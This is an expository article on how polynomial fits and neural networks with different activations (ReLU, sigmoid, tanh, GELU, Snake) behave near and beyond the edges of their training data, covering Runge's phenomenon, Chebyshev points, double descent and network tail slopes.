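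Another explanation is that the edge disappears when the points are treated as angles on a circle. With x = cos θ, a polynomial in x becomes a sum of cosines in θ, and the Chebyshev points become evenly spaced angles. If θ continues around the full circle, the cosines repeat, and every angle has data on both sides. Trefethen (2011) notes in *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature* that polynomial fitting at Chebyshev points is therefore equivalent to Fourier analysis, which engineers use constantly and nobody considers dangerous.

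No other arrangement of points does much better, because any set of n + 1 points has a Lebesgue constant above (2/π) log(n + 1) + ½, which is about 2.4 for 21 points.

Trefethen argues that textbooks have turned two real problems into general warnings against polynomials. One of the six myths he lists is that polynomials through more and more points diverge as the degree rises. Georg Faber proved in 1914 that no fixed scheme for placing points works for every continuous function, but Chebyshev points work for any function whose steepness is bounded, which covers almost any function in practice. Polynomials through these points reproduce 1/(1 + 25x²) to 15 digits at degree 182, and e^x at degree 14. The second problem, Runge's divergence, comes from even spacing, and Trefethen thinks people have wrongly extended it to polynomials in general.

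High-degree polynomials can be computed accurately, despite another myth that they can't. The computation does fail if one solves for the weights on 1, x, x², and so on. High powers of x are nearly alike inside the range, so tiny rounding errors cause huge changes in the weights, and at degree 60 the method has no accuracy left. Trefethen admits that he spread the myth by using this method in one of his textbooks. A formula that Herbert Salzer published in 1972 computes the curve directly from the readings and is stable. Trefethen used it to plot a polynomial through a million Chebyshev points on a laptop in about 30 seconds.

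The other myths mostly concern numerical integration, the choice of a "best" polynomial, and finding where a polynomial is zero. The trouble with finding zeros also comes from using powers of x as a basis, and it goes away with Chebyshev polynomials.

Anyone who can choose where to take measurements can therefore avoid the Runge phenomenon, but people who analyse existing data usually don't have that choice. In *Impossibility of Fast Stable Approximation of Analytic Functions from Equispaced Samples*, Platte, Trefethen and Kuijlaars (2011) prove that no method can fully make up for even spacing. If a method's error falls exponentially with the number of points for every function analytic in some fixed region, its sensitivity to errors in the readings must grow exponentially. This holds for splines (polynomial pieces joined together), rational functions and methods that adapt to the data.

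Their proof relies on polynomials that are small at every data point but large in between. Among polynomials of degree d that stay between −1 and 1 at n evenly spaced points, the largest reaches about C^(d²/n) between the points, where C is a constant above 1. If d is around √n, the exponent is about 1 and the polynomial can't get very large. If d is n/10, the exponent is n/100 and the polynomial can become enormous as n grows. A least-squares fit to evenly spaced readings is therefore stable only up to about degree √n. Demanet and Townsend's limit on the degree for extrapolation, ½√N, comes from the same effect.

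### Noisy data and the edge

Least squares with a low degree and plenty of data avoids the wild swings, but its predictions are still least reliable at the ends. Suppose N readings are evenly spread between −1 and 1, and each has independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the degree d is well below √N, the variance of the prediction at x is approximately

(σ²/N) · [P₀(x)² + 3P₁(x)² + 5P₂(x)² + … + (2d + 1)P_d(x)²]

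where P_k is the k-th Legendre polynomial. These polynomials are orthogonal, which means that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the range. The noise in each fitted weight is therefore nearly independent of the noise in the others, and the variances simply add up. The factors 3, 5, 7 and so on appear because P_k² averages 1/(2k + 1) over the range. The less a basis function varies, the harder it is to measure its weight.

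Every Legendre polynomial equals 1 at x = 1, so the sum there is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2d + 1) = (d + 1)². The variance at the edge is therefore about (d + 1)²/N times the noise variance. The average over the whole range is (d + 1)/N times the noise variance, so the variance at the edge is d + 1 times the average. The multiple of the noise variance at a given input is that input's leverage, as defined earlier.

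The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction, in units of σ, for 1,000 readings. In the "crowded inputs" row, the readings are distributed like Chebyshev points.

| Fit | x = 0 | x = 0.95 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, even inputs | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Degree 9, even inputs | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Degree 9, crowded inputs | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.6 |

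With 1,000 readings in the dataset, the degree-9 prediction is as precise as the average of about 165 readings at the centre, but only 10 at the edge. By x = 1.1, it is less precise than a single reading, while the straight-line prediction is hardly less precise than it was at the edge.

Polynomial fits go wrong just inside the edge because a flexible curve relies mostly on nearby data. At the centre, readings on both sides constrain the curve. At the edge, one side has no readings, so the curve can tilt up or down at its end without getting much farther from the other readings. A straight line cannot do this without moving everywhere else.

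Crowding the inputs helps more inside the range than outside it. It cuts the standard deviation at the edge by more than half, but the standard deviation at x = 1.1 is still 1.6σ. Even Hoel and Levine's placement, which is the best possible for predicting at that one point, gives about 0.86σ there at degree 9.

These figures include only the noise. If the true relationship is curved, the straight line also has a systematic error, which may easily outweigh its advantage at the centre. The case against degree 9 is much stronger near the ends. Doubling d + 1 doubles the standard deviation at the edge, and bringing it back down takes four times as many readings. With 1,000 readings, a fit of degree 30 is about as noisy at the edge as a single reading, so √N is again roughly the highest reasonable degree.

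### Is a high degree the culprit?

Everything so far suggests that the degree should stay well below the number of data points. A Python experiment tests what happens when the degree is far above that number. The true curve repeats every 2 units of x and has two nearly vertical stretches, which polynomials follow poorly. The data are 50 readings at random inputs between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The test error is the root-mean-square distance between the fitted and true curves at 10,000 inputs in the same range.

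A straight line has a test error of 0.65, and a polynomial of degree 5 has 0.2118. At degree 49 there are 50 weights for 50 readings, so the curve passes through every reading, and the test error rises to about 67 million. At degree 10,000 the error depends on the basis. It is even higher than at degree 49 with powers of x, but with Legendre polynomials it is 0.2156, almost as low as at degree 5, although this curve also passes through every noisy reading.

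Up to degree 49, the choice of basis changes the fit only through rounding error, because only one polynomial fits the 50 readings best. At degree 10,000 there are 10,001 weights, and infinitely many polynomials pass through all 50 readings. The software returns the minimum-norm solution, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A curve's weights depend on the basis, so the minimum-norm solution does too.

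The powers of x are a poor choice here because high powers are close to zero except near the ends of the range. For example, x¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003 at x = 0.9 and has 30 zeros after the decimal point at x = 0.5. Adding high powers therefore lets the curve change a lot near the edges but very little in the middle. Legendre polynomials oscillate across the whole range, and those of higher degree oscillate faster. The minimum-norm solution uses the low-degree ones for the overall shape and gives the many others tiny weights, which lets the curve make small, rapid changes to pass through the noisy readings. In the experiment, the first few dozen terms of the degree-10,000 polynomial gave the general shape.

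### Double descent

Double descent is the fall, rise and second fall of the test error as a model gains weights. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly. Double descent became famous through neural networks, which often have far more weights than training examples and still predict well. But Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989 and argues that ordinary linear models reproduce and explain it. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) illustrates it with Legendre polynomials of degrees 1 to 50.

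In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer and colleagues explain the peak with the singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a table of numbers into independent directions. In this case the table has one row for each reading and one column for each basis function. Each direction is a particular mixture of basis functions, and its singular value s measures how strongly that mixture varies across the training inputs. Below the threshold, the error in the prediction at a new input is a sum over the directions, with terms of the form

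(1/s) × (how much of the direction the new input contains) × (how well the direction matches the errors in the readings)

The errors here are whatever the best possible model of this kind would leave unexplained in the training data, including noise. A term is huge only if the singular value is small, the new input contains the corresponding direction, and the errors line up with that direction. If any one of these conditions fails, the peak disappears. For instance, if the true function is a polynomial of degree 5 and the readings are perfect, there are no errors, and a polynomial of degree 49 recovers the function exactly, apart from rounding.

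This formula also accounts for where the bad predictions occur. The weakly measured mixtures are polynomials that are close to zero at all the data points. With evenly spaced points, these polynomials are largest between the last few points, so they affect predictions most in the edge strip. With random points, they can also be large in any wide gap.

The peak falls at the threshold because the smallest singular value is lowest there. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that each added basis function can only lower this value or leave it unchanged while there are fewer weights than readings, and can only raise it or leave it unchanged once there are at least as many. Beyond the threshold, added functions give the model new ways to fit the readings, so it no longer depends on a mixture that the data barely measure.

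A polynomial can still predict badly at degrees beyond the error peak. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, prove that with the Chebyshev basis, the minimum-norm polynomial through any fixed set of points approaches zero almost everywhere in the range as the degree goes to infinity. It still passes through every reading, but in ever narrower spikes. If all the readings are 1, the curve is eventually close to 0 over most of the range. Once the degree is high enough, a plain average of the readings usually predicts better than the polynomial.

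They conjecture that Legendre polynomials eventually fail in the same way, only far more slowly, because the higher-degree ones shrink slightly too slowly to prevent it. In their tests with 15 evenly spaced readings and degree 1,000, the Chebyshev fits were always far from the true function, while the Legendre fits roughly followed it. This suggests that the good result at degree 10,000 depends on the degree being high but not too high. More data also helps. When the Python experiment used 600 readings instead of 50, the highest-degree Legendre fits beat every low-degree fit.

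The powers of x can also be a good basis. Wein and Wojtowytsch consider functions whose power series has no negative weights, such as e^x, and choose the polynomial through the data with the smallest sum of absolute weights. If x = 1 is among the data points, that sum cannot be smaller than f(1), and it equals f(1) exactly when none of the weights is negative. For positive x, a polynomial without negative weights rises and bends upward, and so do all its derivatives, so it cannot oscillate much between data points. They prove that their fits approach the true function as the data become denser, if the data points lie between 0 and 1 or are symmetric about 0.

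The trouble at the edges returned for functions without this property, such as the absolute value |x| and Runge's 1/(1 + 25x²). The ordinary polynomial through Chebyshev points is certain to converge for both functions. But the minimum-norm curves fitted to them at 15 Chebyshev points, using powers of x and a degree far above 14, swung widely near the ends. Placing the points well is therefore not enough if the rule for choosing among the many exact fits is poor.

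### Penalizing high powers more

The minimum-norm solution treats all weights alike. Wilson proposes an order-dependent penalty, which makes the weights on high powers more expensive than those on low powers. For a polynomial with weights w₀ to w_J, the fit minimizes

(misfit to the data) + (w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + … + γ^J w_J²), with γ > 1

If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest penalty uses only w₀ and w₁, even if the polynomial is allowed to have degree 150. If the data have a complicated shape, the higher powers reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson calls this preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method settle on one of the many functions that fit the data equally well, and a soft one makes some functions less likely without excluding any.

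Wilson used γ = 2 with a polynomial of degree 150. It described data from a simple function and a more complicated one reasonably well, and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Another test compared ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that had an increasing penalty. On three problems, the penalized polynomial did as well as the others or better at every training set size. It behaved like the quadratic when there were few data points and used its extra flexibility when there were many.

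Because of this result, Wilson criticizes a well-known example in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, in which a Bayesian criterion selects a polynomial of intermediate degree. Bishop assumes beforehand that the weights on all powers are equally likely to be large. Wilson argues that the criterion prefers an intermediate degree only because of this assumption, and that it could have selected an arbitrarily high degree if the weights on higher powers had been penalized more heavily.

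The choice of penalty is closely related to the choice of basis. Weighting the penalty on w_k² by γ^k is the same as penalizing all weights equally after replacing each power x^k with the smaller function (x/√γ)^k. Wein and Wojtowytsch do something similar when they divide each Chebyshev polynomial T_k by a factor that grows with k. In a companion paper, they find that with a suitable factor, minimum-norm fits to evenly spaced readings of a narrow hump, 1/(1 + 36x²), show true double descent.

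Large errors inside the range arise when the degree is close to the number of readings, or when the rule for choosing among exact fits allows the curve to swing near the ends, so a high degree alone does not cause them.

### The same fits outside the range

All of these tests measure errors between −1 and 1, where Legendre and Chebyshev polynomials never exceed 1 in absolute value. Outside that interval they grow at the rates given earlier. At x = 1.01, the Legendre polynomial of degree 10,000 is about 10⁶¹². Even if its weight in the fit were only a billionth, that term would contribute a number with more than 600 digits. The polynomial that was about as accurate as a quintic inside the range would be useless at x = 1.01, while the quintic would still be of moderate size.

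Some of the high-degree polynomials that Wein and Wojtowytsch fitted using powers of x were indistinguishable from the true function across the whole range of the data, but changed rapidly just below x = −1.

The interval on which the basis stays small can be wider than the training range. The Python experiment also fitted Legendre polynomials of degree 10,000 to 25 readings between −0.5 and 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, where there were no data, the fitted curve fell smoothly toward zero. Rescaling the inputs into the middle of the interval from −1 to 1 can therefore move the explosion farther from the data. But the fitted curve fell toward zero because of the preference for small weights, and the true curve did not go to zero there.

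An order-dependent penalty moves the explosion outward in a similar way. Suppose that γ = 2, the degree is 150 and the inputs run from −1 to 1. For a given total penalty, the largest possible size of the curve at x is proportional to

√(1 + (x²/2) + (x²/2)² + … + (x²/2)¹⁵⁰)

This limit is 1.41 at the edge of the data, 1.59 at x = 1.1 and 6.9 at x = 1.4. Past x = √2, about 1.41, each term is larger than the one before it, and the limit grows to about 20,000 at x = 1.5 and 5 × 10²² at x = 2. A larger γ moves this rapid growth farther out but also increases the penalty for fitting fine detail inside the range. Between the edge and √γ the curve stays moderate, but the data no longer constrain it, and the penalty largely determines its shape.

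## How ReLU networks continue past their data

Past its outermost kink, a ReLU network with a single input variable predicts a straight line, so no higher powers of x dominate far from the data. The line can still be badly wrong. Its error depends on where the last kink lies and on the slope that training gives the last piece.

### One kink per hidden unit

In a network with one input and one hidden layer of m ReLU units, the i-th unit contributes a_i·max(0, w_i x + b_i) to the output. This term is zero on one side of x = −b_i/w_i and a straight line of slope a_i w_i on the other. Each unit therefore puts one kink in the curve, and m units produce at most m + 1 straight pieces.

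Units with positive w_i are on to the right of their kinks, and units with negative w_i are on to the left. Beyond the rightmost kink, every unit of the first kind is on and every unit of the second kind is off. The prediction is then a line whose slope, the tail slope, is

sum of a_i w_i over all units with w_i > 0

The tail slope on the left is the same sum over the units with w_i < 0. Since different units set the two slopes, one end of the curve can be steep while the other is flat. Networks with more layers can have more kinks than units, but the number is still finite, and the curve is a straight line beyond the last one. Units that level off, such as tanh, produce tails that flatten out.

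*Exactness at Inference* works through x² on the range from −3 to 3. Inside the range, the network follows the curve with short straight pieces. The curve's slope at x = 3 is 6, so if the last piece is short, it lies close to the line 6x − 9. Past x = 3, the network continues roughly along that line.

| x | True value, x² | Line, 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 0.01 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12 | 0.25 |
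| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |

The error is exactly (x − 3)², the squared distance past the edge. For any smooth function, the tangent line's error near the edge is roughly half the second derivative times the squared distance, so a straight continuation is fairly accurate for a short distance. A real network does slightly worse than the tangent because its last linear piece has some width. If the pieces are 0.5 wide, the last one has a slope of about 5.5, and the prediction at x = 6 is about 25.5.

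More data improve the fit mainly by moving the kinks to better places. *Exactness at Inference* describes networks with 12 hidden units fitted to x² on this range. Increasing the number of readings from 5 to 150 raised the number of noticeable kinks only from 10 to 12, but the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

### Why the line starts near the data

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, which guarantees only that its prediction eventually becomes straight. The formula allows a unit to have its kink at x = 1,000, and the curve could bend anywhere before that.

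In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a network with six hidden units on the line y = 2x + 1, using 100 inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six kinks started at x = 1, training adjusted every unit and the test error fell steadily. In a second run, one kink started at x = 2, just past the last input. That unit output zero for every training input, so changing its constants had no effect on the training error, and gradient descent didn't change them. Past x = 2, the unit switched on and added its untrained slope. The test error stayed higher than in the first run.

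An explanation of how networks usually continue must therefore cover training as well as the formula. In 1992, Etienne Barnard and L. F. A. Wessels, and separately Pamela Haley and Donald Soloway, showed that MLPs failed to extrapolate simple polynomials. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found a general pattern behind such failures and proved it for one class of networks.

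Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Such a network is infinitely wide, starts from random constants of a particular scale, and learns by infinitesimally small steps of gradient descent on the squared error. Each constant then barely moves, and training becomes equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are to the network:

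NTK(x, x′) = the average, over random starting constants, of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x responds to a small change in each constant. Two inputs are similar if the same adjustments change both outputs. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights that make the curve pass through every reading. The curve is also a minimum-norm solution, like the polynomial fits with more weights than readings, but its basis consists of infinitely many ReLU-type functions with random kinks.

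Many of these kinks lie outside the data. If the network has one input, and w and b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, half of the kinks are more than 1 unit from zero, about 6% are more than 10 units away, and about 0.6% are more than 100 units away. The curve therefore never becomes exactly straight, but fewer and fewer kinks remain farther out.

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues makes this precise for any number of inputs. As the distance t from the origin grows in a fixed direction v, the slope of the prediction along v approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

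A unit is on at the point tv when t(w·v) + b ≥ 0, which is the same as w·v + b/t ≥ 0. When t is large, b/t is tiny, so whether the unit is on depends only on the direction v, unless w·v is nearly zero. In the proof, the units with w·v nearly zero fill a thin wedge whose angle is about 1/t, and this angle determines the rate in the theorem. The other units no longer switch on or off as t grows, so their sum is a straight line in t.

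A rate of 1/t is slow, and the theorem does not give the size of the deviation just past the edge, so Xu and colleagues also measured it. They trained networks on more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, varying the depth, width, learning rate and starting constants. For each trained network they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the data out to ten times the size of the range. They then fitted a straight line to these predictions and calculated R², the share of their variation that the line accounts for. The main text describes R² as always above 0.99, but the more exact figure, in the appendix, is that R² exceeded 0.99 in over 96% of cases.

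A threshold of 0.99 is fairly strict. Between x = 1 and x = 11, a straight-line fit has an R² of about 0.96 for x² and about 0.98 for the square root of x, so networks following either curve would have missed the threshold. But R² over that whole range gives little information about the first few percent past the edge. A single kink there, like the one at x = 2 in the six-unit network, could change the slope while barely changing R².

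### Which functions a network can continue

If a ReLU network's predictions become straight along every line out from the origin, it can correctly extrapolate only functions that do the same. Xu and colleagues tested this with up to eight inputs and 20,000 training points. The training inputs lay within 0.5 or 1 of zero, and the test inputs ranged as far as 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They succeeded on linear functions with many different settings, and with suitable settings on the L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which has creases but is straight along any ray from the origin.

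With one input, the L1 norm is |x|, which two hidden units reproduce exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). *Exactness at Inference* uses this function as a positive control. A ReLU network trained on an interval that includes zero recovers |x| and extrapolates with essentially no error, so poor training or too few data points do not explain the failure on x². A quadratic polynomial extrapolates x² perfectly but gets |x| badly wrong.

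Even if a ReLU network can represent a function exactly, it needs training data that show all of the function's kinks to extrapolate correctly. A network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it continues in a straight line instead of producing the other 47. The same can happen with |x|. If all the data points lie between x = 0.5 and x = 3, they fit the line y = x, and the simplest continuation gives −3 at x = −3 instead of 3.

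Even a linear function can be hard to learn if the data lie on one side of the origin. Ordinary linear regression without a constant term can recover a linear function of d inputs from d linearly independent points. Xu and colleagues prove that 2d points are enough for a network in the NTK regime if they are d mutually perpendicular points and their opposites. When they computed the predictions of infinitely wide networks for 100 training sets of this kind, the test error was zero up to rounding. The opposites are included because a unit that is on for one point may be off for its opposite, so data on one side leave some units undetermined.

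Their Theorem 2 extends this to random samples. If the training range contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, the network's predictions approach the true linear function everywhere as the number of readings grows. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, errors were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 or when some inputs were always positive or always negative.

Many real inputs break this condition. Phosphorus readings, for example, are always positive. Subtracting each input's average fixes this by putting the origin in the middle of the data, but it doesn't help when a combination of inputs is missing. If the dataset has no very deep lake in a heavily farmed watershed, the rays in that direction contain no data, and the network may extrapolate even a linear relationship incorrectly there.

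An analyst can sometimes rewrite a problem so that a network has only linear steps left to learn. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. Networks given only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. They did better when also given each body's mass times the displacement to it, divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity can be computed from the original inputs, but it already includes the nonlinear part of Newton's law, so the network only has to add up the contributions.

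### Why the location of zero matters

Theorem 1 describes points far from the origin. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) studies the opposite case, where all the training data lie very far from zero in one direction and the new input is close to zero. For the same type of infinitely wide network, Kim proves that the prediction near zero approaches a quadratic function as the training data move farther away from zero.

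Random initial biases put many more kinks near zero than far from it. When a network predicts near zero, its curve crosses many kinks and so keeps bending. If the training data are far enough from zero, they affect all of these kinks almost equally, and the curve bends at a nearly constant rate, as a quadratic does. The bending can vanish in certain directions.

The result is a limiting case and does not contradict Theorem 1, but it shows that a network's predictions can depend on where the input scale has its zero, unlike those of a least-squares polynomial. For a network trained on temperatures around 300 kelvin without rescaling, absolute zero is far from the data and in the middle of the network's random kinks.

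### Just inside the edge

High-degree polynomials can be inaccurate even within the range of the data. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves that certain simple ReLU networks avoid this problem when the readings are exact. These networks have one input, one hidden layer and a separate linear term, and they have the smallest sum of squared hidden-unit weights among all such networks that pass through every reading. Training with a very weak penalty on large weights might produce one of them, but Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent does.

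Between the first two readings and between the last two, these networks follow the straight line that joins them. Elsewhere they may bend slightly between readings, but they are never steeper than the steepest line between two neighbouring readings. For Runge's function, 1/(1 + 25x²), with 21 evenly spaced readings from −1 to 1, the network's error in the outermost gaps is at most 0.0004, while the polynomial of degree 20 through the same readings is wrong by about 60. Near the peak, where the polynomial is accurate, a network that joins the readings with straight lines is wrong by about 0.04, though other networks of this kind come closer.

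Noise changes the picture. Passing through every noisy reading requires many sharp kinks, and gradient descent avoids them if its steps are large enough. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, explain why. With step size η, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the training error, as a function of the network's constants, is at most 2/η. They prove that this limits the sum of

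(change of slope at a kink) × g(position of the kink)

over all kinks. The limit is roughly 1/η plus a term that grows with the noise.

The weight g becomes very small toward the ends of the data. For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0002 at x = 0.9. A kink at 0.9 can therefore be about 800 times as sharp as one at the centre while using the same share of the limit. This is why the accuracy guarantees of Qiao and colleagues cover only the interior, which for evenly spread inputs can be the middle two-thirds of the range. There the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5), where n is the number of readings. This is close to the best rate any method can achieve for functions of this type.

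Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis to the whole range, including the edge strip. With one input, the guaranteed rate at which the error falls slows to n^(−4/11), and they prove that the worst-case error cannot fall faster than n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the mean squared error tenfold takes about 18 times as many readings in the interior, and between 100 and 560 times as many over the whole range for the hardest functions.

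These are worst-case results, and a trained network may do better at the edges. But with many input variables, most of the volume lies in the edge strip, and Liang and colleagues measured a large effect. Gradient descent with large steps produced units that had large weights but were active on very few training points, a pattern they call "neural shattering", and the mean squared error was about 1.1. Adding a penalty on squared weights prevented the pattern and cut the error to about 0.055.

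### Is the failure milder than a polynomial's?

Far enough past the data, a ReLU network's failure is milder than that of a polynomial of degree two or higher, because the network's straight-line tail grows more slowly. Near the edge, the comparison depends on the slope of that tail, which can be very large.

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and noise makes the last two readings −0.1 at x = 0.98 and 0.1 at x = 1. The straight line through them has a slope of 10. The networks in Hanin's theorem continue along this line indefinitely and predict 5.1 at x = 1.5. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, two neighbouring readings differ by 0.2 or more about 16% of the time.

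The network's error in the last gap is at most 0.1. A fair comparison is with polynomials that also stay within 0.1 of the true value inside the range. The Chebyshev growth law limits their error at a point x outside the range to at most 0.1 times T_n(x), where n is the degree.

| Model | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with tail slope 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 90 |
| Quadratic, at most | 0.14 | 0.35 | 20 |
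| Degree 5, at most | 0.47 | 6.2 | 158,000 |
| Degree 10, at most | 4.2 | 756 | 500 billion |

The network's error is much smaller than the worst case for a degree 10 polynomial. At x = 1.5 it about equals the worst case for degree 5, and it exceeds that closer to the edge of the data. It also exceeds the worst case for a quadratic out to x = 49.

The table compares one unlucky network with the worst-case limits for polynomials, whose typical errors are smaller. The more important difference is that, if the degree is known, a polynomial's error inside the data range limits its error outside. A ReLU network can fit just as closely inside the range and still have any tail slope, because its last kink can be arbitrarily close to the edge.

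For networks that pass through every reading, more data can make extrapolation worse. With 101 evenly spaced readings between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the slope of the last piece has a random error of about 7. With 1,001 readings, the last two are ten times closer together, so the error is about 70. A least-squares straight line through all 1,001 readings would have a slope error of only about 0.006.

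Large training steps do not necessarily prevent such a tilt. They limit how much the curve can bend in total, which stops gradient descent from settling on a curve that passes through every noisy reading, but a single sharp kink near the edge hardly counts toward that limit. With 101 readings, a kink at x = 0.98 counts about 1/50,000 as much as the same kink at the centre.

A penalty on large weights is more effective because it adds the same amount to the loss for a given change of slope wherever the kink is. The tilted piece improves the fit to only two readings out of 101, which lowers the mean squared error by about 0.0002. Even a weak penalty on a slope of 10 can outweigh that reduction. The tail slope then depends on more of the readings near the edge, so noise in the last two affects it less.

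## Networks that level off, and networks that only seem to

The activation function largely determines what a network does far from its data. With ReLU the output becomes a straight line, while with some other activations it flattens out or repeats. GELU, a common activation, does not flatten a network on either side. Polynomials never level off unless they are constant.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped activation that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden layer of units a_i·s(w_i x + b_i), plus a constant c. As x increases, each unit with positive w_i approaches a_i and each unit with negative w_i approaches zero. Far to the right, the prediction therefore approaches

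c + sum of a_i over all units with w_i > 0

and far to the left it approaches c plus the sum over the units with negative w_i.

*Exactness at Inference* describes a sigmoid network with 64 hidden units fitted to x² between −3 and 3. The true value at both edges is 9, but beyond them the network levels off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. Matching the data requires a slope of about 6 at x = 3, and the units that have not yet saturated there keep raising the prediction until they do. The plateaus have different heights because different units determine them.

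The plateau bounds the prediction but not the error, because x² keeps growing. This contradicts the paper's reason for calling the failure gentler than ReLU's, which is that the error is bounded. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the plateau is off by at least 77, while the straight line that a ReLU network roughly follows is off by 49. A plateau stays close to the true function only if that function levels off too.

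Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that a tanh network of any depth approaches a constant along every straight path away from the origin. The constant depends on the direction, so a network with one input has two plateaus and a network with several inputs can have a different one in every direction. In their experiments, networks with 512 hidden units learned x, sin x, x² and tanh x from inputs between −5 and 5, excluding those between −1 and 1. Outside the data, the tanh networks levelled off and the ReLU networks went to infinity.

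Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated the tanh function well but failed on the other target functions they tested. Even when the activation matched the target, the training range had to be wide enough. Between −0.5 and 0.5, tanh stays within about 0.01 of a straight line, so training data from that range give almost no information about where the curve levels off.

### Why GELU networks grow on both sides

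GELU is a standard activation in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Its formula is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below z. GELU is a smoothed ReLU, and the two differ by only about 0.004 at z = 3 and z = −3. A single GELU unit rises in a nearly straight line on one side and flattens toward zero on the other, but a network of GELU units need not do the same.

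It doesn't, because the sign of a unit's input weight w_i determines which side is flat, just as in a ReLU network. The simplest example adds one unit of each sign:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

The factor 2Φ(x) − 1 approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum grows like |x| in both directions.

*Exactness at Inference* reports the same pattern in a trained network with 64 GELU units, again fitted to x² between −3 and 3. The input weights were positive for 34 units and negative for 30. Summing a_i w_i over each group gave a tail slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, closer to the data, it followed x² better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

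Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 hidden units, 14 had both positive and negative input weights and diverged on both sides. The remaining network, which also fitted the data poorly, had only positive input weights. All its units switched off on the left, so its prediction returned to the constant c there. This is plausible only in small networks, because if the signs were random, four units would all have the same sign one time in eight, and 64 units practically never would.

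### Periodic activations

No network with ReLU or tanh units can continue a repeating pattern indefinitely, because its tails are straight or flat. A network with sine units can, but it is hard to train. Shifting a sine unit's constant b by 2π gives the same function, so the training error has infinitely many equivalent low points. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which doesn't indicate the overall period. Xu and colleagues had similar trouble with cosine activations and used them only on targets with one or two inputs.

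Ziyin and colleagues propose an activation called Snake, which adds a wave to a rising line:

x + sin²(ax)/a = x + 1/(2a) − cos(2ax)/(2a)

The Snake activation function never decreases, which makes training easier. A wide enough network with one hidden layer of Snake units can provably approximate any well-behaved periodic function everywhere, not just within the training range. In a test on the sine with a = 10, the trained network continued the wave at the right frequency, though its height was slightly off.

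The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, report that networks with Snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether or not training could adjust the frequency. In one test, a single Snake unit had to learn a signal produced by another Snake unit with frequency a = 1. Its frequency started at a random value between 0.7 and 1.3, usually settled at a nearby wrong value, and reached 1 in only a small fraction of runs. Larger networks often ended up with higher frequencies and used the nearly straight part of Snake to connect the data points.

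A small error in a wave's learned frequency shifts the prediction further with each period. If the frequency is 1% too high, the prediction is half a cycle ahead after 50 periods and has the wrong sign. Belcak and Wattenhofer had more success with a population of networks that each started from a different guess at the period. Each network received the remainder after dividing x by its guess, so every input fell within one cycle. The algorithm kept refining the best guesses.

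The table summarizes the tails of networks with one input and one hidden layer. Swish is another smoothed ReLU, and Ziyin and colleagues' argument also applies to it.

| Activation | Far to the right | What sets the tail |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, Swish | Straight line | Slope: sum of a_i w_i over units with w_i > 0 |
| Sigmoid | Constant | c plus the sum of a_i over units with w_i > 0 |
| tanh | Constant | c plus the sum of a_i over units with w_i > 0, minus the sum over units with w_i < 0 |
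| Sine | Waves of limited height | All the weights |
| Snake | Straight line plus waves | Slope: sum of a_i w_i over all units |

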